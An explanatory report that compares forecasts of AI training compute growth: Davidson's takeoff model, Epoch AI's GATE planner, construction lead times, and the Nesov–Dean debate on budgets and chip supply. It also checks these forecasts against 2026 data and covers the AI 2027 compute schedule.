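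The fastest change is in the share of the world's chips that a single training run uses. Davidson lets spending on the largest run triple every year while that share is rising. He estimated in 2023 that the share could grow by another three to four orders of magnitude, but expected only one or two of these to remain by 2030. At his rates, growing the share by one order of magnitude takes about three years. The table gives yearly growth after wake-up, before any contribution from AI doing research, with orders of magnitude in brackets.

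| Quantity | While the share is rising | Once the share reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 3x (0.48) | 1.26x (0.10) |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.26x (0.10) | 1.26x at first (0.10) |
| Software efficiency | 1.36x (0.13) | 1.36x (0.13) |
| Effective compute | 5.1x (0.71) | 2.2x at first (0.33) |

So the model contains a sharp slowdown, caused by a limited supply of chips even though investors are still eager to spend. Davidson rounds the two rates to 0.7 and 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The second is higher than in the table because hardware progress gradually speeds up.

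Automation can reverse this slowdown. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, crossing the four orders of magnitude between 20% and full automation takes about 12 years without any automation and about five with it, so average growth rises from 0.33 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. Most of the acceleration comes near the end. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling times are 3.1 years for FLOP per dollar and 2.9 years for software. Two years before, both are 1.2 years, and in the final year they are 0.3 and 0.2 years. By then world output doubles in 0.7 years, which Davidson considers too fast because the model leaves out the time companies need to deploy AI.

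Spending also has limits. The largest training run can cost at most about 1% of world GDP, and hardware research has the same limit. Cotra's 1% limit applied to the largest national economy, so Davidson's is several times higher. Davidson's limit rarely matters, because the simulations usually reach full automation before spending reaches it.

The model determines only part of this investment. It calculates when wake-up happens and how fast GDP grows, but Davidson chooses the investment growth rates that follow. He writes that the model "makes hacky assumptions about how investments change" and does not represent investors' incentives. For example, it cannot produce a boom that ends because AI companies disappoint their investors.

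### Why the published dates differ

Sources give several dates for the Full Takeoff Model, between 2034 and 2045.

| Source | Type of result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Median of 10,000 simulations | 2043 |
| *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* | Median of simulations | 2045 |
| Davidson | One run with best-guess inputs | 2044 |
| AI Futures Project | Davidson's chosen settings | 2040 |
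| Davidson | Median with a lower compute requirement | 2034 |

The two simulation medians of 2043 and 2045 probably come from different versions of the same analysis. The time from 20% to full automation also differs, at 2.9 years in Davidson's report and 3.6 years in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. Part of the two-year gap between the medians could come from a difference in milestones. The description gives a date for AGI, which Davidson defines as AI that can perform every cognitive task. Full automation can come slightly before AGI if slightly weaker systems get much more time to think.

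That extra thinking time may also explain the 2040 date in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project. Davidson reports that letting AI use more computation on each task brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. The 2044 date in his comparison with Cotra's model appears to leave this effect out. Subtracting five years gives 2039, close to the AI Futures Project's 2040. It is a result for one set of inputs, so it does not contradict a median of 2043 or 2045 across thousands of sets.

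The compute requirement matters more than any of these differences. Lowering its median from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP moves the median date from 2043 to 2034. With the original distribution, the middle 80% of simulations runs from 2030 to beyond 2100. Some of that width comes from Davidson's assumption that if investment grows quickly in one area, it probably grows quickly in the others too. He later suspected that he had set these correlations too high.

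The feedback has a smaller effect on the date. For the best-guess requirement, Davidson estimates that early AI systems bring the date forward by about six years compared with Cotra's model, and faster spending growth by about two more. Other changes push his forecast later, so the net difference is six years. If the final requirement stays the same, a wider gap between partial and full automation brings full automation forward, because AI has more time to help with research before it can do everything.

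### The planner in GATE

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has no wake-up. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), instead describes an imaginary social planner who runs the world economy for the benefit of a typical household. Each year, the planner divides world output between consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital, and divides the available compute between training AI and running it. The planner maximises

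∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

where c is consumption per person, β is a discount rate of 5% a year and g is population growth. The parameter η, set at 1.45, makes extra consumption less valuable as people get richer. When consumption has doubled, another dollar counts for only 37% as much. A computer searches for the best plan by starting from a guess and improving all the yearly decisions together, looking up to 160 years ahead.

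The rest of the loop resembles Davidson's. More compute allows larger training runs, which enable AI to perform more tasks. This raises output, so the planner can invest more. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP of effective compute, a figure Epoch AI again takes from Cotra. Extra computation while a model is running can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of that training compute.

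In GATE, ten times as much research spending raises the growth rate of hardware or software efficiency by only 38%, because the growth rate scales with spending to the power of 0.14. Better hardware improves only newly bought chips, while better software also improves those already in use. About 30% of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

### Adjustment costs and technical limits

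The planner cannot buy unlimited chips at the normal price. GATE includes adjustment costs, which make each additional unit more expensive when the industry expands quickly. If additions in a year equal a fraction r of the existing stock, the cost per unit, as a multiple of the normal price, is

((1 + ar)^χ − 1) / (χar)

with a = 2 years and χ = 4. Adding 10% to the stock costs about 1.3 times the normal price per unit. At 50% it costs 3.75 times as much, and at 100% ten times. From that point, increasing total spending a hundredfold raises the amount of new compute only about fourfold. *GATE* bases the two-year value on the time from starting to build a chip factory to production. The exponent is a judgement that computing capacity is much harder to expand than ordinary capital.

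Hardware and software also have maximum efficiencies. The paper multiplies each growth rate by the fraction of the original orders of magnitude of improvement that are still left before the maximum. Hardware starts at 10^18 operations per year per dollar and can reach 10^23. After it gains 2.5 of those five orders of magnitude, it improves at half the rate that research would otherwise produce. The hardware maximum follows Davidson's method, which combines the best possible energy efficiency of current chip technology with very cheap electricity.

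The software maximum is much more speculative. The paper's list of inputs gives a total gain of 10^4, while its explanation gives 10^5. Davidson's comparison of AI training with the computation in a human upbringing would allow a gain of about 10^12.

These limits can slow progress early. Suppose that without them, research would keep software improving at its starting rate of 70% a year. A maximum of 10^4 would halve that rate after about nine years, in 2034, and a maximum of 10^5 would halve it after about eleven. Hardware improvement starts at 27.5% a year, and that rate would take about 29 years to halve. The planner's extra research would make both slow down sooner. Another limit, on the heat that computing releases into the environment, is about ten orders of magnitude above the compute available for running AI in 2025, so it does not affect the 2030s.

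### The $25 trillion result

Under GATE's default inputs, the optimal investment in AI is far above actual spending. In Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* (2025), the model's planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. By comparison, GATE's starting value for actual spending on AI computing hardware is about $200 billion a year.

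The planner does not wait for revenue because full automation would be so valuable. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. If full automation is ten years away and extra investment brings it forward by one year, the extra year of labour, valued at $50 trillion, is worth about $31 trillion today at a 5% discount rate. On this simple calculation, spending $25 trillion once would pay off if it brought full automation forward by about ten months. The calculation ignores both the additional growth that AI would create and the lower value of money to a richer society.

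The planner can act this way because it knows that AI will eventually automate every task, that society will receive the benefits, and roughly how much compute automation will take. It also controls the whole economy and doesn't need to persuade lenders. Real investors have none of these advantages. In a separate essay on compute scaling, Epoch AI researchers wrote that GATE "(dubiously)" predicts that such a large investment is optimal. They expect investors to scale up investment about tenfold at a time, checking the returns before each new increase. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

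GATE's developers also have doubts about its results. Its default settings imply that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "far too aggressive to be plausible". The launch post attributes the unrealistic investment partly to the assumption that AI software can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI says that the results are not its forecasts and that the numbers are less reliable than the general patterns. It adds that the search for the best plan can go wrong for some inputs.

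Three optional additions make the model more cautious. One, the research wedge, makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research by a constant factor. It represents companies that invest too little because competitors can copy their discoveries. Potlogea and Ho set the factor at ten and found that investment in 2025 barely changed, probably because research spending has weak effects in GATE and the wedge does not apply to buying chips.

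Uncertainty about automation matters more. In Potlogea and Ho's version, the planner assigns a 50% chance each to AI never automating more than 30% of tasks and to AI automating all of them. Together with the research wedge, this reduces initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around $16 trillion a year. The planner cannot tell the two possibilities apart until AI passes 30% of tasks, when it learns that full automation is possible.

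The third addition prevents workers from moving to other tasks when AI replaces them, so the remaining tasks limit growth more. With all three additions, the economy grows 12% a year when AI can automate 40% of tasks. In the default version, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can automate only 30%. Growth passes 30% a year when AI can automate roughly 50–70% of tasks in the default version, but only around full automation in the cautious one.

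Potlogea and Ho do not know why companies invest so much less than the amount that is optimal in the model. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply, or have noticed a flaw in GATE's assumptions. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, is less sure that companies underinvest in AI research, because they do not pay for the wider risks AI creates and a race for a monopoly could even make them invest too much for a while.

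GATE greatly overestimates current investment, so its investment path is weak evidence about when spending growth will slow. Its mechanisms are more useful, especially the rising cost of rapid expansion.

### When growth slows, accelerates or reaches a limit

Both models can produce very different growth after 2030 without a change in their equations.

| Compute growth after 2030 | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
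|---|---|---|
| Slows | The largest run reaches its maximum share of the world's chips before AI automates much research | AI investment already takes a large share of output, and output grows slowly |
| Accelerates | Wake-up comes after 2030, or AI takes over most research tasks | Automation speeds up economic growth, or an uncertain planner learns that full automation is possible |
| Reaches a limit | Spending on one run reaches 1% of world GDP before full automation | Hardware and software approach their maximum efficiency |

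In the Full Takeoff Model, growth in compute after 2030 depends heavily on the date of wake-up. In Davidson's best-guess run, AI can automate 20% of tasks around 2039, so wake-up comes somewhat earlier in the 2030s and is followed by faster growth. If wake-up had come in the mid-2020s, the largest training run could have reached its maximum share of chips by about 2030. Growth in effective compute would then fall by about half unless AI was already doing a good part of the research. Epoch AI estimates that three leading companies used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, which suggests that the largest run has less and less room to increase its share, although a single run uses only some of a company's chips.

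The slowdown lasts longest when the compute requirement is high and AI remains of little use until shortly before it can do everything. Davidson thinks avoiding full automation until after 2060 would probably require both conditions. AI would then automate few tasks while growth depended on ordinary increases in spending, and hardware and software research would slow further once spending on it stopped rising as a share of GDP.

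In GATE, spending jumps at the start. Once investment reaches 24% of world output, its share could at most quadruple, even if people consumed nothing, so spending cannot grow much faster than the economy for long. Compute grows fastest just after the jump. Its growth then slows towards the combined growth rate of spending and hardware efficiency, as each year's purchases become smaller relative to the stock. If the economy grows at 3% a year and FLOP per dollar at 27.5%, this combined rate is about 30% a year. Economic growth of 23% would raise it to about 50%.

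Uncertainty can delay part of the increase. If AI passes the 30% mark in the 2030s, a planner who had been holding back has reason to invest more, which could cause a second acceleration. Golub's main criticism, which applies to this stage, is that GATE keeps ρ constant. AI that helps experienced workers today may replace them later, so the bottleneck could tighten or loosen as automation proceeds. After full automation, economic growth stops accelerating in GATE because the model includes no general technological progress outside AI.

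GATE also has no explicit construction lead times, so a planner willing to pay enough can expand the compute stock at almost any speed.

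## Budgets, construction times and chip supply: when growth breaks and what rate remains

Unlike GATE's planner, a real company has to wait for data centres, power plants and chip factories to be built, and its investors usually want to know what the last expansion earned before they pay for the next one. Some forecasters use these practical limits to estimate when compute growth will slow and how fast it will continue afterwards.

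### Lead times and the trillion-dollar cluster

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated companies' lead times at each level of investment. A lead time is the time from planning a project to using what it produces.

| What the company needs | Value of its compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
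| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new leading chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

The estimates come from recent projects and industry averages. Meta, for example, waited six months for 10,000 chips. ASML, which supplies much of the equipment for leading chip factories, delivers its machines in 12 to 18 months, and installing them and reaching good output brings the total wait to about two years. New American chip factories took around two and a half years to build in the 2010s, not counting permits. For the largest data centres and power plants, Edelman and Ho chose values near the low end, because big sites open in phases and strong demand from AI companies may remove some of the usual obstacles.

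They use the rule that each tenfold increase in investment adds about one year, which is the slope of a straight line through the table. The rise is uneven, though, because the step from an upgraded factory to a new one is a single tenfold increase and adds two or three years.

OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time. Its spending on compute had risen from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, a factor of about 2.2. At that pace, $15 billion would grow to $1 trillion in 5.3 years, by late 2030. Edelman and Ho put the date at around 2030, but expect longer lead times to delay it to around 2035.

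The rule alone gives a shorter delay. $1 trillion is 1.8 orders of magnitude more than $15 billion, so the last project's lead time is 1.8 years longer than today's. Adding that to late 2030 gives 2032 or 2033.

The delays must accumulate for the date to slip to 2035. The essay confirms that they do but gives no formula. One rule that reproduces the date is that the company decides on each 2.2x step only after seeing what the previous step earned. Each step used to take a year. Now each one adds about four months to the lead time, and that delay carries over to every later step. The first five steps take 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5 years, and the remaining third of a step takes most of another year. The total is 10.2 years, which ends in the second half of 2035. Under this reconstruction, growth falls gradually from 2.2x a year to about 1.3x.

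The forecast therefore depends as much on how investors behave as on how long construction takes. If the company orders its next data centre before the last one has opened, the extra lead time delays it only once, and growth falls from 2.2x to about 1.8x. If it can predict demand well enough to order everything earlier, growth doesn't have to slow. If the increments are tenfold, as Edelman and Ho expect, the company waits only about twice on the way to $1 trillion and gets there in 2032 or 2033.

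The essay is also inconsistent about the rule. Its forecast uses one year per tenfold increase, but it later says the true figure could be four months "instead of 8 months". The table shows when OpenAI's compute would reach $1 trillion under each value.

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Delay counted once | Delay counted at every 2.2x step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2031 | 2032 |
| 8 months | 2032 | 2034 |
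| 12 months | 2032 | 2035 |

Edelman and Ho give several reasons why the slowdown could be milder. Investors may not have to wait for a finished product if better benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic productivity, let them predict returns. Construction can also go faster. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. A government could pay for a crash programme, companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and robots might eventually speed up building. There is little evidence on how much time extra money can save. The slowdown could also be more severe, because the estimate leaves out some possible bottlenecks, such as training enough workers.

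The forecast also covers a company's whole stock of compute. The compute used for a single training run can keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if the company gives it a larger share of that stock.

### A fixed budget after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov calculates how much one training system can cost, leaving construction times aside. He compares the largest systems at two-year intervals.

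| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10^18 | not given | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | 10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2028 | Extrapolation | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |

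From 2022 to 2026, computing power grows about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year. From 2024 to 2026, the cost of a system rises from about $4.5 billion to $25 billion, or 2.35x a year. The rest of the growth comes from better chips. An H100's worth of computing costs about $45,000 in 2024 and $22,000 in 2026, so computing per dollar improves 1.42x a year, close to the long-run trend.

If costs keep growing 2.35x a year, the largest system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI has become much more capable by then. He therefore holds the budget fixed after 2028, so training compute grows only 1.4x a year, from better price-performance.

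Six years at 3.55x multiply training compute by 3.55^6, or about 2,000. At 1.4x a year, repeating that gain takes

t = ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 7.60 / 0.336 ≈ 22.6 years

which Nesov rounds to 22, so the second 2,000-fold increase is complete around 2050. The slowdown is a sudden break with no taper. His limit of $140 billion is close to the median cap of $165 billion in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which spending also reaches around 2030.

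One commenter on the post gave a reason for a limit of roughly this size. Judging by today's largest technology companies, a product mildly useful to everyone in the world earns about $100 billion a year. If AI stays at that level, one company could perhaps afford a $200 billion project every two years, with $140 billion going to computing hardware. If AI can do a good part of the world's jobs, the market is tens of trillions of dollars a year. Another commenter thought such estimates too speculative and expected investors to follow actual revenue, so a forecast of investment should start with a forecast of revenue.

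A second 2,000-fold increase would probably also bring a smaller gain in ability, because developers will run short of text. Many recent models are sparse, using only a small part of the network for each token, or word fragment, and such models need more text for the same compute. Nesov calculates that a very sparse model trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion. Repeating text five times works nearly as well as having five times as much, and up to fifteen repetitions remain somewhat useful, but even fifteen would provide less than half of the ideal amount.

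All of this assumes that AI does not become a transformative commercial success before 2030. Nesov wrote in the comments that he does not particularly expect this but cannot confidently rule it out.

### Counting chips instead of dollars

Romeo Dean, an author of the AI 2027 scenario and its compute forecast, replied to Nesov under the username romeo. He proposed leaving money out of the calculation and multiplying physical quantities:

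training compute = chip efficiency × chip output × share of chips used × training time

For the next three years, Dean expected chip efficiency (operations per second per square millimetre of chip) to grow 1.35x a year, chip output (the total area of AI chips that factories produce) to grow 1.65x, and the share of the world's chips that one training run uses to grow 1.5x. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's 3.55x.

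Two of these factors include gains that cannot continue. Dean estimated that AI chips took up only 5–10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. Chip designers could therefore expand into existing factory capacity as fast as suppliers delivered memory and packaging (joining chips and memory into one unit). Once that capacity is full, output can grow only as fast as the industry builds factories. Another commenter expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028, about when budgets would. The share used by one run also stops growing at some point.

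After the break, Dean's median estimates are growth of 1.3x a year in output and 1.2x in efficiency, with a constant share. Training compute then grows 1.56x a year, so a further 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years (ln 2,000 / ln 1.56). The date moves from 2050 to 2045.

Dean suspected that part of the difference came from profit margins. Nvidia sells each chip for far more than it costs to make, and Nesov's calculation treats that margin as permanent. If investment stopped growing, competition should push prices down, so the same budget would buy more chips.

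Nesov answered that lower margins could not save much time. He estimated that a system with 100,000 H100 chips costs about $49,000 per chip, of which $33,800 is for the server and the rest is for networking, land, buildings and power. Even if 90% of the server price were profit, removing it would cut the total by only about 60%. At growth of 1.4x a year, that would save 2.8 years out of 22.5. If margins fell before 2029, the saving would speed up growth in the 2020s and make the later slowdown look sharper. Dean agreed that margins did not explain the whole difference and suggested that a completely fixed budget might be too pessimistic.

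Nesov then revised his budget by comparing AI to the dot-com boom. The largest telecommunications projects of around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 money, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI follows a similar pattern, the leading company of 2050 can spend $420 billion a year, three times $140 billion. A training system that uses two years of that spending would cost $840 billion. This sixfold increase brings the second 2,000-fold gain forward by about five years, to 2045.

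Dean and Nesov settled on growth of about 1.55x a year from 2028 to 2045. Dean broke this down both as 1.3x output times 1.2x efficiency and as 1.1x spending times 1.4x price-performance. Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s, then faster growth from a lower base, so 1.55x is only an average.

Their agreement is less solid than it looks. If a dollar buys 1.4x as much computing each year while a square millimetre of chip delivers only 1.2x as much, a dollar must buy 1.17x as much chip area each year. Over 17 years, the price of chip area would have to fall by a factor of about 14, unless savings elsewhere in the data centre make up the difference. Nesov wrote earlier in the same discussion that wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, are getting more complicated to produce, so their price per unit of area will probably not fall.

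### Price-performance after spending levels off

Dean addressed this problem in a later comment that projects price-performance to 2045, assuming no AI able to do all human cognitive work arrives before then. Computing per unit of chip area had been growing 1.35x a year, with about 1.25x coming from denser transistors and 1.1x from Nvidia's designs. He expects this total to slow to 1.25x. He also expects chip area per dollar to grow 1.1x a year, partly from a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's margin shrinks and partly from a 5% yearly fall in manufacturing costs. Multiplying the two rates gives price-performance growth of roughly 1.4x a year, the rate Nesov had assumed.

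The fourfold gain is probably too large. A reply pointed out that Nvidia's margin is only about 25% of the cost of a whole data centre, so removing it would let the same money buy 1.33x as much. Over twenty years, a fourfold gain adds about 7% a year to price-performance, while a 1.33x gain adds 1.4%. With the smaller gain and Dean's other numbers unchanged, price-performance grows 1.33x a year.

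Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, raised a more basic objection. He thought that steady improvement in chips probably requires exponentially growing research budgets, which chip sales pay for. If spending on chips stops growing, research spending at Nvidia and its suppliers stops growing too, and efficiency gains could fall to nearly zero. Growth in chip spending and in price-performance would then slow together, which Nesov's calculation does not allow for.

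Nesov replied that he meant the 1.4x as a reference point for adjusting predictions and was not claiming confidence in it. People have often struggled to predict what would keep the trend going, but it continued anyway. Chip improvements also take many years, so the benefits of the 2020s spending boom may arrive in the 2030s.

Todd's mechanism is plausible, but "nearly zero" seems too strong for the first two decades. In Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative hardware research produces about five doublings of computing per dollar, and a year's research adds roughly 5% to the cumulative total. If research spending then stays constant, the total takes 20 years to double. Computing per dollar improves 32-fold in that time, an average of 1.19x a year, with the yearly improvement falling from about 1.28x to 1.13x. Growth of 1.4x a year would bring an 837-fold gain over the same period.

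The table shows how long a further 2,000-fold increase takes under these assumptions. It also includes a constant 1.3x improvement, which Josh You uses as the historical rate for AI chips in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| After the break | Compute growth per year | Years for another 2,000x |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, price-performance 1.3x | 1.30x | 29 |
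| Fixed budget, price-performance 1.4x | 1.40x | 23 |
| Budget 1.1x, price-performance 1.33x | 1.46x | 20 |
| Budget 1.1x, price-performance 1.4x | 1.54x | 18 |
| Chip output 1.3x, chip efficiency 1.2x | 1.56x | 17 |
| Budget 1.1x, price-performance averaging 1.19x | 1.31x | 28 |

### Longer runs and a larger share of the world's chips

Longer training runs and a growing share of the world's chips let training compute outpace chip production, but both gains have limits.

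The limit on training time comes from competition with later runs. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date. It can start early on today's chips, or wait and train for a shorter time on a larger and better system. If available computing power grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on the fixed date delivers compute in proportion to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. At 3.55x a year, g is 1.27 and the best length is about nine and a half months, close to the nine-month limit that Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach around 2027.

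Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a looser limit of one year per training run. For 19 leading language models with known training times, it calculates how much compute the same hardware would have delivered in a full year. That amount has grown 3.2x a year (90% interval 2.3x to 4.3x), while actual training compute has grown 4.8x. The two trends meet in March 2029. Epoch AI's analysis gives a 90% interval of February 2028 to November 2030 for that date, but its summary gives 2026 to 2036. Once the trends meet, runs cannot get longer, and growth falls to 3.2x a year unless developers add hardware faster.

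The change would probably be less abrupt than this. Companies that release new models every few months have a reason to keep runs short, so runs could stop lengthening well before they reach a year. But a slowdown in hardware makes longer runs worthwhile. In the formula above, the best length rises from nine and a half months to almost three years if growth in computing power falls from 3.55x to 1.4x a year. If later runs also benefit from software that improves 3x a year, the best length rises only from about five months to eight. Epoch AI calculates that allowing three-year runs would delay the limit to 2031. Nesov's estimates use runs of three and a half months, and he expects them to lengthen once hardware growth slows. Lengthening them to nine months would increase the computing power per run as much as almost three years of growth at 1.4x a year.

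OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share then doubles in about two and a half years and exceeds 80% after five, around the end of 2030. If four or five companies grew that quickly, they would reach the limit of the world's supply sooner.

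Training compute would grow much more slowly if training runs stopped getting longer and their share of computing power stopped rising, even if the world's chip supply kept growing at the same rate. Longer runs now contribute 1.4x a year and the rising share contributes 1.33x. Dividing today's 5x annual growth by both leaves 2.7x, close to the 2.5x annual growth in the computing power of chips sold worldwide.

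### The projections against 2026 data

Most of the short-term projections from 2025 have held up well or turned out too low.

| Projection made in 2025 | Data from 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute spending grows 2.2x a year | About 3x |
| The largest training system grows 3.55x a year | The largest single site has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's Abilene site equals 1.1 million H100 chips in 2026 | 1.0 million due in November 2026 |
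| World output of AI computing grows about 2.2x a year | 2.5x |
| The largest system of 2026 costs $22–28 billion | $35 billion for a site equal to 700,000 H100 chips |

The biggest miss is in AI companies' spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Edelman and Ho's trend, before any delay, would have reached less than $30 billion by mid-2026. Anthropic's spending is growing even faster, at 4x a year, and came close to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI.

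This changes the date but does not refute the lead-time argument, because the rule predicts only a small delay in the first year. Starting from $50 billion in mid-2026 and growing 3x a year, OpenAI's spending would reach $1 trillion in 2029. If each tenfold increase adds the same extra year, it would reach $1 trillion in about 2031, four years earlier than Edelman and Ho expected.

Construction data give some support for longer waits. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. In June 2026 it projected that no site would be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 (equivalent to 1.1 million H100 chips) until the second half of 2027. Growth should then catch up with the trend when two much larger sites open. The larger one, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, although Edelman and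 Ho had cited late 2029 or 2030 for it.

Nesov's 2028 system would need the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips, four times as many as Hyperion will have in January 2028. A company could connect several sites, but this is still uncommon. A commenter on Nesov's post had already warned that there was too little talk of sites on that scale and that they might not appear until 2029–2031.

The evidence on cost is mixed. Epoch AI puts the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana at $35 billion, or about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, more than twice Nesov's estimate for Abilene. Part of the gap may come from the chips, because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own Trainium2. If large systems generally cost twice as much as Nesov thought, they would reach his $140 billion limit about ten months sooner. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that the cost of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every 13 months,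 or grown 1.9x a year. At that rate, the cost would rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $140 billion about eight months later than he projected.

Chip production has followed the pattern Dean described. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI chip output in 2025 was limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processor dies. There is no sign yet of the falling prices he expects in a slowdown. Renting a graphics processor became about 30% more expensive in the first months of 2026 because demand was growing faster than supply.

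Whether budgets slow the growth of computing power before 2030 now depends mostly on the hyperscalers, the companies that build most of the world's largest data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that their capital spending will be $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI finds that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash that their businesses generate before investment, has grown 23% a year, as The Next Web (2026) reports. In June, Epoch AI expected spending to overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued for four more years, the companies would be spending 3.6 times their operating cash flow and would have to borrow or raise the difference.

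Financial analysts expect growth to stop well before that. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their average forecast for hyperscalers at $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion in each year to 2030. Spending would then plateau one year earlier than Nesov assumed. But such forecasts have recently been much too low. The consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

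The world's stock of computing power would keep growing for several years even if spending on chips stayed flat. Suppose sales of computing power grow 2.5x a year until 2027, spending then stays constant, computing power per dollar improves 1.3x a year and no chips are retired. The stock grows 1.8x in 2028, 1.6x in 2029 and 1.5x in 2030, so it is about four times as large at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2027. If the leading companies' share of the stock keeps growing by a third each year, their computing power grows almost tenfold over those three years.

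Revenue could keep budgets growing for longer. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. That is nearly half of the $100 billion a year that the reply to Nesov suggested for a mildly useful product. But Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4x growth after the leading companies' share stops rising would require the world to more than double its AI investment every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. If hyperscalers' spending instead slows to match their cash flow, which grows 23% a year, and price-performance improves 1.4x a year, sales of computing power still grow about 1.7x a year, somewhat faster than the 1.55x that Nesov and Dean agreed on.

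## Growth schedules in scenario models: AI 2027, the AI Futures Model and METR's simplified version

A growth schedule is the simplest way to put a slowdown into a timeline model. The modeller sets compute growth rates for each year in advance, and events in the simulation don't change them. The AI Futures Project has used schedules since AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

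### Compute in AI 2027

Romeo Dean, who worked out the 1.55x estimate with Nesov, also wrote the scenario's compute projections. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25x a year through December 2027, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips to 100 million. He assumed the same growth in chip efficiency (1.35x) and chip output (1.65x) as in his reply to Nesov. He expected the leading company's share to grow by about 1.5x a year, from 5% at the end of 2024 to as much as 20% three years later. Its compute would therefore grow 3.4x a year, or about 40-fold over the three years.

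The 1.65x figure comes from limits on packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean thought suppliers could double their capacity for both each year, but that newer designs would be harder to make, which would reduce the growth by a factor of 1.2. He expected the company's spending on compute to grow about 2.4x a year and reach $100 billion in 2027, when its revenue would be $140 billion. He projected $40 billion in compute spending for 2026, less than the $50 billion now expected from OpenAI, the company he used as his model.

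The scenario's detailed numbers stop in December 2027, but Dean gives one rate for the years after. As the spare capacity in TSMC's factories runs short, he expects growth in chip output to fall from 1.65x to around 1.25x. If chip efficiency keeps improving 1.35x a year and nobody retires any chips, his figures continue like this:

| Year | Produced that year (million H100 equivalents) | World stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
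|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 | 40 | 2.2x |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 | 2.5x |
| 2028 | 101 | 201 | 2.0x |
| 2029 | 171 | 372 | 1.8x |
| 2030 | 288 | 660 | 1.8x |

Growth in computing power would slow more for the leading company than for the world as a whole. If its share of the world's AI computing power kept growing 1.5x a year from 20%, the company would be using all of it by the end of 2031. If the share stays at 20% from 2028, the company's annual growth drops from 3.4x to 2x within a year. The compute forecast behind AI 2027, one of the fastest well-known scenarios, therefore implies a slowdown shortly after the story ends.

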